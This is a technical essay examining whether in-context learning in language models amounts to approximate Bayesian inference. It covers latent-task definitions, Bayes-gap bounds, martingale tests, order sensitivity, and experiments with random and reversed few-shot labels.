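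Restricting what counts as a task can make the division unique. For instance, if every task must be a coin with a fixed bias, de Finetti's theorem leaves only one possible prior. Researchers have not agreed on such a restriction for ordinary text.

### Tasks as features of documents

Documents have authors, genres and topics whether or not anyone trains a model on them. If these are the latent tasks, they could help explain in-context learning. If removing one kind of document from the training data removed the matching ability, that would support this view. Models trained on GINC did fail on concepts missing from their training data, but the equivalent test on web text would usually require expensive retraining. An ability that matched no kind of document would count against the view.

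One difficulty is that features of documents are coarser than the tasks in prompts. For the Curie prompt, Xie and colleagues take the concept to be the Wikipedia biography, and going from a name to a nationality is only part of that. Knowing that a text is a biography doesn't tell you whether the next word should be a nationality or an occupation. The Stanford AI Lab post says that a concept may be a combination of many latent variables, which it groups into one for simplicity.

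The post also describes an awkward case in which GPT-3 learned almost perfectly from examples to label sports as animals and vegetables as sports. Presumably no genre or topic produces text like this. The post suggests the model could be combining operations that are useful in ordinary text, such as swapping and copying.

Hahn and Goyal (2023), in *A Theory of Emergent In-Context Learning as Implicit Structure Induction*, worked out a theory along these lines. They replaced the fixed list of tasks with an open-ended set, which a grammar builds from reusable operations. A task's description length, D, is the number of nodes in the tree that builds it. For an ideal predictor tested on prompts of every length up to n examples, they proved that the total number of errors is at most proportional to

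$$R_n + D(\text{task})$$

where R_n measures how much longer the description gets when the text repeats one operation on n different things. If R_n grows more slowly than n, the error rate falls to zero.

This makes the notion of a task partly testable, because it predicts which tasks should be harder. When Hahn and Goyal trained small transformers on text from such a grammar, tasks with longer descriptions did tend to need more examples. The transformers could also combine two functions that had never occurred together in training. Models trained on a five-concept dataset like GINC could not solve the test tasks.

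However, description length depends on which operations count as basic. If "nationality" is one operation and "country of birth" is two (find the birthplace, then its country), the theory favours "French" for Curie. It favours "Polish" if "country of birth" is basic and "nationality" is built from several other operations. Hahn and Goyal say they are agnostic about the description lengths of real concepts such as "capital" and "biggest city". The experimenter chooses the basic operations in an artificial grammar, but nobody chooses them for ordinary text, so the problem of how to divide tasks becomes the problem of how to divide operations.

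### Tasks as useful fictions

If tasks are useful fictions, theorists may divide them however they like, as long as the division helps. Many different mixtures make identical predictions, which supports this view. Practical results that are hard to get without talking about tasks would also support it. The view would be less plausible if one particular division kept succeeding in unrelated tests, since that would suggest the division was real.

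In *Large Language Models Are Latent Variable Models*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) make the best early case for usefulness. They treated eight text-classification datasets as eight tasks. For each task, they added ten new tokens to the vocabulary of a version of GPT-2 and trained only those tokens' vectors, so that putting the tokens before an input helped the model predict its label. They then selected, from 100 candidate examples, the four that made the model give these tokens the highest probability.

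The selected examples also helped other models, including much larger ones. Across eight GPT models, they raised accuracy by an average of 12.5%, in relative terms, over randomly chosen examples. Selecting examples with random tokens instead of the trained ones gave no improvement, so the benefit came from training the tokens. But the researchers had decided in advance to treat each dataset as a task. The experiment shows that this division is useful, but it doesn't show that the models divide text in the same way.

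They are similarly pragmatic about cause and effect. The label comes first in some tasks, as when a reviewer forms an opinion and then writes the review, while the text comes first in others, as when readers vote on whether a review is helpful. Wang and colleagues chose the direction for each dataset by checking which gave higher accuracy, so their choice doesn't establish how the documents were produced.

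### Tasks as what the model represents

Researchers can also look for tasks inside the trained model. If differently worded prompts for the same task produced a shared internal state, and altering that state changed the answer, that would support the view that real prompts have a latent task to infer. Finding no such state, or one that depended mostly on the wording, would count against it. The task vectors that Yan and colleagues found for dice are a small-scale example of a shared state.

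Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, found evidence of shared task representations in a full-size language model. They examined attention heads, the components that move information between tokens, and translated each head's output into the words it most favoured. For prompts that ask for a country's capital, some heads' outputs translated to "cities" and similar words. On average, 73% of the heads whose outputs described a task were the same whether the prompt gave instructions or examples. Strengthening these heads' outputs led the model to answer correctly on some prompts where it had failed.

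They also found a counterpart to the Curie problem. When examples fitted both "the company that makes this product" and "the country it comes from", the heads for the wrong task could become active and lead to a wrong answer. The activity of these heads is better evidence of competing tasks than the answer alone would be.

But the researchers supplied the list of tasks here too. They counted a head as naming a task if, for at least 10% of the prompts, at least one of its ten top-ranked words was on their list. The method therefore can't find a task they didn't list. Whether two prompts involve "the same task" can also depend on which representation a researcher examines. Yang and colleagues note that earlier work on a different representation, called a function vector, found mostly separate heads for instructions and examples.

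A model's internal tasks may form a space rather than a list. *In-Context Learning Operates as Concept Subspace Learning* (2026) represents tasks as points in a low-dimensional space. Replacing one concept's coordinates with another's redirected a model's predictions towards the new relation, while most control replacements had little effect. However, the theory identifies this space only up to rotation, so the data can determine the space of tasks without determining which axes are the individual concepts.

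Asking a model to state the task is a poor substitute for examining its internals. Liu, Wan and Liu (2026), in *Beyond Prediction*, gave four language models from 2024 and early 2025 either 100 or 200 labelled examples, enough to leave only one possible rule. Each input had seven or eight attributes, and the rule depended on at most three or four of them. The models predicted new labels with 67% to 83% accuracy, but applying the rules they stated gave only 50% to 63%, where guessing would give 50%. The stated rules were almost never entirely correct and typically included nearly every attribute.

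The models may have represented the right rule without being able to state it, or they may have predicted fairly well without representing it. Training can also separate the ability to state rules from the ability to predict labels. After Liu and colleagues trained a smaller model only to state rules, it stated 96% of them correctly but predicted labels no better than chance, though this training may have disrupted its ability to answer in the required format. Training on both tasks gave 97% and 98%, respectively.

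Even if researchers found a model's tasks, those tasks could not explain everything the Bayesian account was meant to explain. Xie and colleagues derive in-context learning from concepts in the data. If a task is instead defined as whatever the trained model represents, it can't explain why training produced a model that represents it.

### Prediction without a unique task

Defenders of the Bayesian account can reply that prediction doesn't need a unique latent variable. Ye and Namkoong, for example, want to work with forecasts of observable data instead of a "fictitious latent parameter." On this view, having many equivalent mixtures is harmless because they all give the same forecasts.

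*Multi-Task Bayesian In-Context Learning* offers a practical version of this reply. Its prompts start with 20 datasets of 50 data points each, which take the place of a description of the latent variable. In the regression experiments, the transformer came very close to a Bayesian predictor that had to infer the prior from the same datasets. But someone still had to decide how to divide the tasks, by choosing which datasets belonged together and marking where each one began.

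The reply is correct about prediction, but accepting it means giving up the explanation that the model learns in context by locating a task. If "nationality" and "where the person is from" describe the same forecasts equally well, there is no fact about which one the model located. The same problem applies to Wies and colleagues' conclusion that in-context learning is "more about identifying the task than about learning it". A forecaster who works out the bias of an unknown coin could be identifying one of infinitely many coins or learning a property of a single coin, and the forecasts would be the same either way.

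It also gives up a prediction. If models locate tasks they acquired in pretraining, they should fail at tasks that were missing from pretraining. But whether a task was missing depends on how one divides tasks. Labelling sports as animals is missing from a list of document types, but a list of operations that includes swapping labels may cover it. To keep the prediction, one has to choose a list before seeing which tasks the model can do.

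## What "approximately Bayesian" commits anyone to

A trained network has finitely many parameters and has seen a finite amount of text, so its forecasts will differ somewhat from the posterior predictive, even if everyone agrees on a list of tasks and a prior. Defenders of the Bayesian account therefore say that models are "approximately" Bayesian, which can mean at least three things. The Bayes gap could be small on average over prompts like the training data. It could be small on each prompt of interest, such as each few-shot prompt. Or the model's forecasts could nearly satisfy the constraints that hold for some class of Bayesian models, whatever the prior.

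Obeying the constraints doesn't make the gap small. A forecaster who is certain that every coin is fair is perfectly Bayesian. But if the flips come from the heads-heavy or the tails-heavy coin, her predictions will stay about 0.08 bits per flip from the posterior predictive, no matter how many flips she sees.

### Average gaps and rare prompts

Low pretraining loss is evidence for the first sense, because the log-loss identity equates a model's excess loss with its average gap. To see what it implies for the second, let ε be the average gap and take any set of prompts with total probability p. Gaps are never negative, so this set can't contribute more than ε to the average:

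$$p \times (\text{average gap within the set}) \leq \varepsilon, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \text{average gap within the set} \leq \frac{\varepsilon}{p}$$

If ε is 0.01 bits and p is 0.0001, the average gap within the set can be as large as 100 bits, which is more than most models could produce. For example, a model that never gives any token a probability below one in a million can't have a gap above 20 bits, so in this case a low average loss doesn't limit the gap within the set any further.

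Suppose a model predicting flips from the two-coin mixture matches the posterior predictive everywhere except after ten heads in a row, when it forecasts heads with probability 0.3 instead of 0.67. The model then makes tails more likely when heads should be, and its expected loss on the next flip is 0.41 bits higher. But the mixture produces ten heads in a row less than 1% of the time, so the mistake adds only 0.004 bits to the average loss on the eleventh flip.

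Rare cases can also make a model look worse than it usually is. *The Coverage Principle* (2025) describes learners that cover nearly all responses well but have infinite cross-entropy because they give no probability to a few that were missing from their training data. A model can therefore have a large average gap and still match closely on most prompts.

For few-shot prompts, p depends on which prompts one counts. Web text has plenty of quizzes, glossaries and tables that repeat a pattern of paired items. Counting all of these gives a larger p and a tighter bound, but the bound then applies to an average that glossaries may dominate. Counting only prompts with four labelled film reviews and a fifth to label gives a much smaller p. For a single hundred-word prompt, p is so small that the bound is useless, and for a prompt with probability zero there is no bound.

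This problem is smaller for the ideal predictor, whose total log loss on a text with probability p is log(1/p), or 13.3 bits when p is 0.0001. Hahn and Goyal use this to bound the ideal predictor's errors, by proving that the training distribution gives correctly completed prompts at least a certain probability. A predictor that is only close to the ideal one on average has an additional error that can grow with 1/p instead of log(1/p).

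The bound is a worst case, and real models probably do much better. A network uses the same parameters for glossaries and few-shot prompts, so learning to predict one should help with the other. But this is an empirical claim about how networks generalise, and it doesn't follow from low pretraining loss.

### The Bayes gap and the posterior variance

*In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* has a detailed theory of the first sense. Its tasks are regressions. To produce a prompt, the process picks a type of function (linear, for example), then a function f of that type, then some inputs with noisy outputs. The score is the squared error in predicting f at a new input. If M is the model's prediction and B is the posterior mean, the average error splits in two:

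$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f - M)^2\big] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(M - B)^2\big]}_{\text{Bayes gap}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}\big[(f - B)^2\big]}_{\text{posterior variance}}$$

The cross term is zero because f equals B on average given the prompt. In the coin example, if the aim is to estimate the coin's bias, the posterior mean after heads, heads, tails, heads is 0.6 and the posterior variance is 0.0178. A model that answers 0.65 has a Bayes gap of 0.0025, so its expected squared error is 0.0203. Better training can remove the 0.0025, but reducing the 0.0178 requires more flips.

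When there are several types of function, part of the posterior variance comes from not knowing which type applies. The theory shows that this part shrinks exponentially with the number of examples, provided each example favours the true type on average. In the experiments, about three examples were often enough to identify the true type.

The main theorem limits the Bayes gap after training on N prompts of k examples each. Apart from constants and logarithms,

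$$\text{Bayes gap} \lesssim m^{-2\alpha/d} + \frac{m}{kN} + \frac{1}{N}$$

where m is the number of features the network computes from each example, d is the number of inputs plus one, and α (at most 1) measures how smoothly the posterior mean changes with the examples. More features allow a finer approximation but take more data to learn. With the best choice of m, the first two terms shrink like (kN) to the power −2α/(d + 2α). For the smoothest case, α = 1, halving them takes 4 times as much data with one input and 45 times as much with eight.

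The general form fit the results of experiments with a GPT-2-style transformer well. A formula using both N and kN explained 91% of the variation in the measured gaps, while a formula using only N explained 3% and one using only k explained 2%.

The paper proves less than the word "provably" in its title suggests. The split into two terms holds for any predictor, since it is the squared-error counterpart of the log-loss identity. The theorem on how the gap shrinks applies to a simplified transformer that gives every example equal attention. It assumes that training finds the best-fitting parameters, that there are finitely many types of function, that inputs are bounded, that examples are independent given the function, and that test prompts come from the same mixture as the training prompts.

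Another theorem relaxes the last assumption. If the inputs come from a different distribution, the gap changes by at most an amount proportional to the distance between the old and new prompts. But the theorem requires the tasks and the noise to stay the same, so it doesn't cover the shift from a Wikipedia biography to a few-shot prompt, which changes more than the inputs.

The paper also suggests that language models have so much pretraining data that the posterior variance is essentially the only error left. The theorem barely supports this, because the guaranteed rate gets very slow as d grows. The true gap may shrink faster than the theorem guarantees, but someone would have to measure it.

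### Martingale tests

Researchers can test the third sense without knowing a model's prior by checking the martingale property. Under this property, a Bayesian who learns from exchangeable flips expects no change in her forecast on average, even many flips ahead. The property also holds for flips she samples from her own forecasts, because those flips carry no information about the coin. So an experimenter can show a model some real flips, let it generate more, and check whether its average forecast drifts.

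Falck and colleagues motivate the test with a drug trial that has results for 50 of its 100 patients. If a model fills in the other 50 and its average forecast changes as a result, no new evidence supports the change. They tested Llama 2, Mistral 7B, two sizes of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 and, in some experiments, GPT-4. They compared the average of the generated values, and the correlations between those values, with the range that a reference Bayesian model produced under the same procedure.

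| Data | Values shown | Values generated | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coin flips | 50 | 25 | Most models within the range, with GPT-4 the main exception |
| Coin flips | 50 | 100 | More frequent departures |
| Normally distributed numbers | 100 | 50 | Clear departures for every model tested except GPT-3.5 |
| Records of a symptom and a disease | 80 | 40 | Departures for both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 |

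They also checked whether the models' uncertainty about the coin's bias shrank at the Bayesian rate as the number of flips grew. It shrank too slowly in Llama 2 and GPT-3.5, and came closer to that rate in Mistral 7B and the larger GPT-3.

Falck and colleagues conclude that they have falsified the hypothesis that in-context learning in language models is Bayesian. They did show that these models, on these data, depart from Bayesian models with exchangeable data. The failures on long sequences are weaker evidence because, as they point out, small chances of error accumulate: a model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step has a 63% chance of doing so within 100 steps. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also did worse on coins than the larger GPT-3, and Falck and colleagues suggest instruction tuning as a possible reason. If they are right, some of the failures are weak evidence about pretraining. All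 of these models are now several generations old.

In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to multiple-choice questions, using the newer but still small models Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-3-7B. They asked each model to answer the same question repeatedly in one sequence. In their main example, Llama's average forecast drifted for about the first five answers and then settled. They interpret the settled forecast as the model's true belief.

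The accuracy figures make this hard to accept. On a set of common-sense questions, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked once, but only 50% of the time when Kim and colleagues took its answer from a long sequence. Starting the sequence with five answers that the model had given independently brought accuracy back to 78%. A model's average could also become steady just because the model copies its earlier answers. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that a steady average is necessary for the martingale property but not sufficient.

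### Order sensitivity

An exact Bayesian can fail the martingale test if she doesn't believe that the data are exchangeable. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 0.1 probability after each flip that someone swaps the heads-heavy and tails-heavy coins. Recent flips are then better evidence about the current coin than earlier ones. She forecasts heads with probability 0.578 after tails, heads, heads, heads, but with probability 0.534 after heads, heads, heads, tails, even though both sequences have three heads and one tail.

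She also expects her forecast to drift. In the first case, she expects it to average 0.562 after one more flip and to move closer to 1/2 after more flips, because the coin may have changed by then. Both results follow from applying Bayes' rule correctly to her model.

Every Bayesian does satisfy a weaker condition, which is that her current probability that the tenth flip will be heads must equal the average of her later probabilities for that flip. But a language model satisfies this automatically, since all its forecasts come from a single distribution over sequences. The martingale test is informative because it compares forecasts for different flips, which requires an assumption about how the flips are related.

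*Elicitation without Backpropagation* (2026) treats exchangeable transformers, which de Finetti's theorem covers, as the simplest case in a larger family of Markov models. *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* also allows the best predictor to depend on order when the examples depend on one another. The mixture of hidden Markov models in Xie and colleagues' theory isn't exchangeable in general either, so finding that GPT-3 is sensitive to the order of its examples would not refute the theory.

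The order of items in real text can be informative. Lists are often alphabetical or go from easy to hard, and later items in a document may correct earlier ones. It can therefore be reasonable for a model trained on web text to use the order of the examples in a few-shot prompt, even if the person who wrote the prompt regards that order as arbitrary.

Some models do seem to learn when order matters. *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) shuffled the earlier trials of psychology experiments 50 times and measured how much the models' forecasts of people's next responses varied. When people judged which of three objects was the odd one out, the order of earlier trials was irrelevant, and the forecasts of fine-tuned models hardly changed. When people chose between payments at different times, each offer depended on the previous answer, and shuffling did change the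 forecasts. (Low variation alone would be weak evidence, because a model that ignored the earlier trials would also show it.)

Removing order sensitivity doesn't make a model Bayesian. In *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2026) trained transformers on bandit problems, in which a player chooses repeatedly between options with unknown average rewards. The Bayesian benchmark was Thompson sampling, which draws a possible average reward for each option from the posterior and picks the option with the highest draw. For normally distributed rewards, each option's number of tries and total reward are a sufficient statistic. Chen and colleagues therefore sorted the history by reward, or replaced the rewards with different numbers with the same average, and checked whether the model's choices changed.

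The choices changed in every setting, even in a model whose decisions were nearly as good as Thompson sampling's. Chen and colleagues then built a network that could not detect order, so sorting could not affect it, but it still failed when they replaced the rewards.

How much this counts against the Bayesian account depends on what "approximately" means. The altered histories are extremely unusual, since fifty independent rewards would arrive in increasing order about once in 3 × 10⁶⁴ histories. The ε/p bound therefore allows almost any behaviour on them. The results count against the claim that the approximation holds on every history, but they are compatible with a tiny average gap.

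The martingale tests avoid this problem because the model generates its own continuations. The best evidence comes from a version that Chen and colleagues trained to predict the next choice and reward in a history. It failed every test with normally distributed rewards, while its decisions closely followed the performance of Thompson sampling. (Another version learned to predict the best option and its reward. Those rewards are biased upwards as continuations, so even an exact Bayesian trained that way could fail.)

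The tests also don't measure how large a failure is. Chen and colleagues recognise that a test of exact equality would reject any model for a trivial discrepancy, so they test whether the average difference is zero. But with 5,000 histories, that test is very sensitive too. If the differences in probability had a standard deviation of 0.02, an average shift of only 0.001 would give a p-value of about 0.0004. Nobody expected a model to be exactly Bayesian, and a tiny p-value shows only that it isn't.

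### Bayesian in expectation

Chlon, Rashidi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Bayesian, In Expectation, Not in Realization*, try to reconcile these failures with good average predictions. They attribute the failures to positional encodings, which tell a transformer each token's position. In the paper's original version, they argue that the martingale violation after n flips shrinks like (log n)/n, and that a transformer still compresses data almost as well as possible when its loss is averaged over orderings.

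That version wrongly treats the martingale property as equivalent to ignoring order. Suppose a forecaster starts with a 0.5 probability of heads and moves a tenth of the way towards 1 after each head and towards 0 after each tail. Her expected change is always zero, so she satisfies the martingale property. But her forecast depends on order, since it is 0.599 after tails, heads, heads, heads and 0.572 after heads, heads, heads, tails.

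The experiment, on a version of GPT-3, doesn't measure martingale violations either. It records the average absolute change in a log probability when the model sees one more flip. An exact Bayesian's forecasts also change with each flip, and taking absolute values stops the rises and falls from cancelling. In a Pólya urn with equal numbers of each colour after 98 draws, the probability of drawing white rises from 0.500 to 0.505 after another white ball, and that change would be counted as a violation under this measure.

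The compression theorem is also weak, because many forecasters much worse than a Bayesian would satisfy it. It allows an excess loss over n flips that grows like √(n log n), which is about 83 for 1,000 flips before constants. The excess loss of a Bayesian with a uniform prior grows like ½ log n, which is about 3.5 for the same number of flips.

A rewritten version has a sounder result about the cost of order sensitivity. Let b be the forecast of a Bayesian who ignores order, q the model's forecast for one random ordering of the examples, and q̄ the average of its forecasts over all orderings. Then

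$$\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\,D(b \,\|\, q)}_{\text{average gap}} = \underbrace{D(b \,\|\, \bar{q})}_{\text{gap of the averaged forecast}} + \underbrace{J}_{\text{cost of order sensitivity}}$$

where J is never negative. Suppose a model shown three heads and a tail forecasts 0.5 for half of the orderings and 0.7 for the other half. Its averaged forecast is 0.6, exactly the two-coin posterior predictive, so the first term on the right is zero. But its average gap is 0.031 bits, all of it due to order sensitivity. Anyone using the model gets the forecast for one ordering, so being Bayesian "in expectation" doesn't make that forecast right.

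The same framework gives a minimum for the gap that doesn't require knowing the prior. For coin flips, if q and q′ are the forecasts for two orderings chosen at random, then

$$\text{average gap in bits} \geq \frac{1}{2\ln 2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(q - q')^2\big]$$

The minimum in the example, 0.014 bits, holds for every Bayesian reference that ignores order, so an experimenter could use it to rule out a claimed tolerance for all of them at once. This seems more useful than testing again whether the violation is exactly zero.

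In the experiments, averaging forecasts over eight orderings of worked arithmetic problems reduced the loss by about 0.07 bits per question, while accuracy stayed near 43%. On questions with supporting passages, it reduced the loss by 0.15 bits per token for Qwen2.5-7B but by only 0.014 for Llama-3.1-8B. The loss due to order sensitivity therefore differs greatly between models, and positional encodings in general can't explain the difference.

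### Stating the approximation

Anyone who claims that a model is approximately Bayesian has to name the reference mixture the model approximates. Mlodozeniec and colleagues instead propose a measure of how close a prediction rule is to being implicitly Bayesian, and they use it to compare several prediction strategies. The measure doesn't specify which Bayesian model the rule matches, so it is a good way to assess coherence. But the forecaster who is certain that coins are fair would get a perfect score, so a good score doesn't show that a model has learned the mixture behind its data.

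Calling a model approximately Bayesian also requires a measure of how far its predictions are from the posterior predictive. If the posterior predictive gives heads a probability of 0.51, a model that assigns 0.49 favors the wrong side but is only 0.001 bits away, while one that assigns 0.99 favors the right side but is 2.3 bits away. Wies and colleagues measure distance by error rates, so in their theorem confusing two nearly tied labels adds little error. The choice of measure also matters in practice, since GINC models with the same validation loss had different accuracies.

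The results from Qwen2.5 show why the claim has to specify the prompts. In the rewritten version, Chlon and colleagues prompted the 7-billion-parameter model with series of number pairs from a noisy linear relationship and compared its next-digit forecast with a Bayesian regression's. The gap fell from 0.39 bits after 25 pairs to 0.13 after 100. When they instead asked whether the next value would exceed a threshold, the model's yes-or-no probabilities didn't match the posterior. They call this an interface mismatch, which may be right, but it means their result for continuing a series of numbers doesn't extend to answering questions about it.

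A tolerance is informative only if it rules out some plausible rival. For example, after three heads and a tail, a tolerance of 0.05 bits rules out a forecaster who copies the observed frequency, but it still allows one who predicts from the likelier coin alone instead of averaging over the coins.

In a harder version of the regression, with two input numbers instead of one, Chlon and colleagues compared the model with a full Bayesian regression and with rivals that ignored one or both inputs. After 100 examples, the model's average forecasts had a correlation of 0.965 with those of the full regression and 0.881 with those of the best rival. After 25 examples, which regression fitted better depended on the measure. The best rival was slightly ahead on the correlation of average forecasts, by 0.891 to 0.880, but the full regression was ahead on a measure that compared the whole distribution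 over digits, by 0.713 to 0.667.

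## Explaining few-shot results after they are known

Proponents of the Bayesian account also use it to explain experiments on few-shot prompts, usually after seeing the results. Philosophers of science call fitting a theory to a known result "accommodation". Most of them now define a prediction as a consequence that the theorist did not rely on when building the theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prediction versus Accommodation* (2018) also gives an older definition, a consequence that nobody had verified when the theory appeared.

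### Why the difference might matter

Karl Popper (1957), in *Science*, argued that a confirmation counts only if the theory risked being wrong. Einstein's theory of gravitation implied that stars near the sun should appear slightly displaced, and the eclipse measurements of 1919 could have refuted it. Popper contrasted this with Alfred Adler's psychology, which could explain opposite actions in the same way. If one man pushes a child into the water to drown it and another dies trying to save the child, an Adlerian could say that both felt inferior and needed to prove that they dared to act. This suggests checking any explanation by asking whether the opposite result would have been just as easy to explain.

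In *Theory-Confirmation and History*, Worrall (2006) traces the problem to a theory's adjustable parts. The wave theory of light doesn't specify the wavelength of sodium light, but a physicist who accepts the theory can calculate it from the fringe spacing in a two-slit experiment. The measurement is excellent evidence for that wavelength, given the wave theory, but it doesn't support the theory itself, because any other spacing would have given some other wavelength. In the same way, a creationist can make creationism fit the fossils perfectly by adding that God made the rocks with fossil-like patterns already in them, but the fossils don't then support creationism.

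Hitchcock and Sober (2004), in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, argue that accommodation is a bad method only when it fails to guard against overfitting, which means fitting the noise in the data along with the pattern. They build on a score due to the statistician Hirotugu Akaike, which estimates how well a model will predict new data:

$$\text{score} = \ln P(\text{data} \mid \text{best-fitting version}) - k$$

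Here k is the number of adjustable parameters. After heads, heads, tails, heads, a fair coin, which has no adjustable parameters, scores −2.77. A coin with adjustable bias fits the flips better, with a first term of −2.25 at its best setting of 3/4. But the penalty lowers its score to −3.25, so it should predict worse than the fair coin.

Many philosophers deny that it matters in itself whether the theory or the data came first. John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction "altogether imaginary". He thought people who propose a theory before seeing the data usually have other reasons for it, and that those reasons are what make it credible. Astronomers had known about the anomaly in Mercury's orbit for decades when Einstein explained it, yet physicists still count it as strong support for his theory. Deborah Mayo adds the example of a teacher who averages her students' test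 scores and then "hypothesises" that the class average is 1121. Although she built the hypothesis from the scores, they could hardly support it better. Worrall agrees that dates are irrelevant, and Hitchcock and Sober agree for cases where everyone can inspect and score the rival theories. When outsiders can't do that, they argue, a record of successful predictions is evidence that the theorist did not overfit.

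Keynes's side seems right that it doesn't matter whether a theory came before or after the result, but being able to fit any result still counts against a theory. If one theory gives a result and its opposite equal probability, and a rival entails the result, then observing the result doubles the odds in favour of the rival, no matter when anyone proposed the theories.

### Random labels

In *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022) took prompts with 16 examples and replaced every label with one drawn at random, so a glowing film review might be labelled "negative". They tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on up to 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions. They used each model with a direct method, which computes the probability of each label given the text, and a channel method, which computes the probability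 of the text given each label. For nearly all models, random labels lowered scores by 0 to 5 percentage points. The average drop was 2.6 points for classification and 1.7 for multiple choice, and prompts with random labels generally still did better than prompts with no examples.

In the Stanford AI Lab post's Bayesian reading, a prompt's inputs, set of possible labels, format and pairing of inputs with labels are all evidence about the latent task. Random labels remove only the evidence in the pairing. If the rest is enough to identify the task as sentiment classification, the model can label a new review using what it learned in pretraining.

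The post doesn't estimate how much of the evidence lies in the pairing of inputs with labels, so its explanation can assume whatever amount fits the result. It says that random pairings increase the noise and that correct ones "can still help". If random labels had ruined accuracy, the explanation would have been that the noise exceeded the signal. Min and colleagues found one case close to this, where random labels lowered the score of GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, by nearly 14 points in classifying the sentiment of financial news.

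In *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023) found that random labels do usually hurt performance. They measured both accuracy and the probability that models gave to the right label, and they added examples until the prompt was full. With LLaMa-2-70B, random labels lowered the average log likelihood of the right label on all nine tasks, for example by 0.51 on film reviews and 0.80 on news topics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, a drop of 0.51 means that the right label typically got about 40% less probability. Accuracy changed less, and for some models hardly at all.

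Kossen and colleagues suggest several reasons why the earlier experiment missed this. It measured only the models' top answers, it stopped at 16 examples although the damage grows with more, and only one of its models had over 20 billion parameters. They also gave models private messages between two of the researchers and asked who wrote each one. All but one of the models learned to do better than chance. They could not have seen these messages in pretraining, so they must have learned something from the labels.

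Kossen and colleagues say that growing uncertainty is reasonable for a probabilistic learner that sees noisy labels. This explanation is also Bayesian, so the Bayesian account fits both the finding that random labels barely matter and the finding that they matter a good deal.

The random-label result still counts heavily against the idea that models learn the whole mapping from the prompt, as an ordinary classifier would, because such a learner could get nothing useful from random labels. Xie and colleagues published their theory the year before, so they can't have built it to fit this result. But the result supports any account in which the mapping comes from pretraining, including one in which familiar formats and words cue a stored skill without the model computing a posterior.

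### Flipped labels

*Larger language models do in-context learning differently* (2023) reversed labels instead of randomising them. Using prompts with 16 examples of each class, it raised the share of reversed labels from 0 to 100% and scored the answers against the true labels, so a model that follows fully reversed examples should score below 50%. One of OpenAI's InstructGPT models, text-davinci-002, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, and Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%. Smaller models mostly kept giving the true labels, and the GPT-3 models fell only to about the level of guessing.

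The Bayesian explanation is that the examples were strong enough evidence to overcome the prior in large models but not in small ones. This explanation leaves the strength of each model's prior open. Lu and colleagues point out that large models presumably have stronger priors about what labels mean, which should make those priors harder to override. If the large models had kept to the true labels while the small ones switched, these stronger priors would have been the explanation.

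People also disagree about whether the result supports the Bayesian account. The Gradient took it as a sign that large models learn something from a prompt and don't merely locate a task they already know. A proponent can reply that the models did locate a task they already knew, which was labelling in reverse.

Later training also changes the result. Flan-PaLM, the instruction-tuned version of PaLM, was better than PaLM at learning meaningless labels such as "foo" and "bar", but its accuracy never fell below chance when labels were reversed. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes fine-tuning that makes models treat labels as arbitrary symbols. This restored the ability to follow reversed labels, even though the tuning data contained no reversed labels. Describing each stage as a change of prior explains the result only if someone can predict which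 way a given kind of training will move the prior.

Kossen and colleagues found that models learn reversed labels only partly. With more examples, accuracy on the reversed rule rose well above chance, but the models stayed less certain than with ordinary labels, and this gap in certainty levelled off instead of closing. Telling the models that the labels were reversed helped only at first. When the labels were "A" and "B", models learned either assignment equally easily, more slowly than ordinary labels but faster than reversed ones. A prior that favours ordinary labels and is neutral about letters would produce this ordering, but it would not by itself produce a permanent gap.

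A more recent test, *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), covers only small models. Their answers matched the reversed labels 51.6% of the time on one set of film reviews and 52.6% on another, which is roughly what guessing would give. The paper also reports a "semantic override rate" of zero, but it counts an override only when an answer matches both the true label and the reversed one, which can't happen when there are two labels. The large models that followed reversed labels are now several generations old, and current ones may not behave the same way.

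### One prior for both findings

A single prior can produce both the random-label and the reversed-label results, even though the first seems to require a strong prior and the second strong evidence. Random labels largely cancel each other out, so the prior still determines most of the prediction, while reversed labels all support the same reversed mapping and together can outweigh the prior.

Suppose a model has two candidate tasks, ordinary and reversed labelling, and under each one assigns probability 0.8 to the label that follows the task's rule. Every wrong label then multiplies the odds of reversed labelling by 4, and every right label divides them by 4. Suppose also that the model always correctly identifies whether a review is favourable. Its most probable answers then reverse only if wrong labels outnumber right ones by enough to overcome the prior.

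| Prior odds in favour of ordinary labelling | Prompts with 16 random labels that make it switch | After 32 reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 1 | 10.5% | Switches |
| 1,000,000 to 1 | 1.1% | Switches |
| 10²⁰ to 1 | None | Doesn't switch |

With any prior odds between about 4,000 to 1 and 10¹⁹ to 1, the model reproduces both findings, with random labels lowering accuracy by less than five points and reversed labels changing the answers. The two findings are therefore compatible, but they hardly constrain the prior. No prior odds, however, would let random labels ruin the model's accuracy while 32 reversed labels had no effect.

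The difference between small and large models is harder to explain with a single prior. The three sizes of PaLM had the same training data, so they have the same posterior predictive. If the smallest ignores 32 reversed labels and the largest follows them, at least one of them must be far from that posterior predictive on these prompts. A modeller could give each size its own prior, but then the prior no longer comes from the data. Alternatively, small models may approximate the posterior predictive poorly. This is plausible, but then approximation error explains their behaviour, rather than a strong prior. The Stanford AI Lab post lists model scale among the things its framework leaves out.

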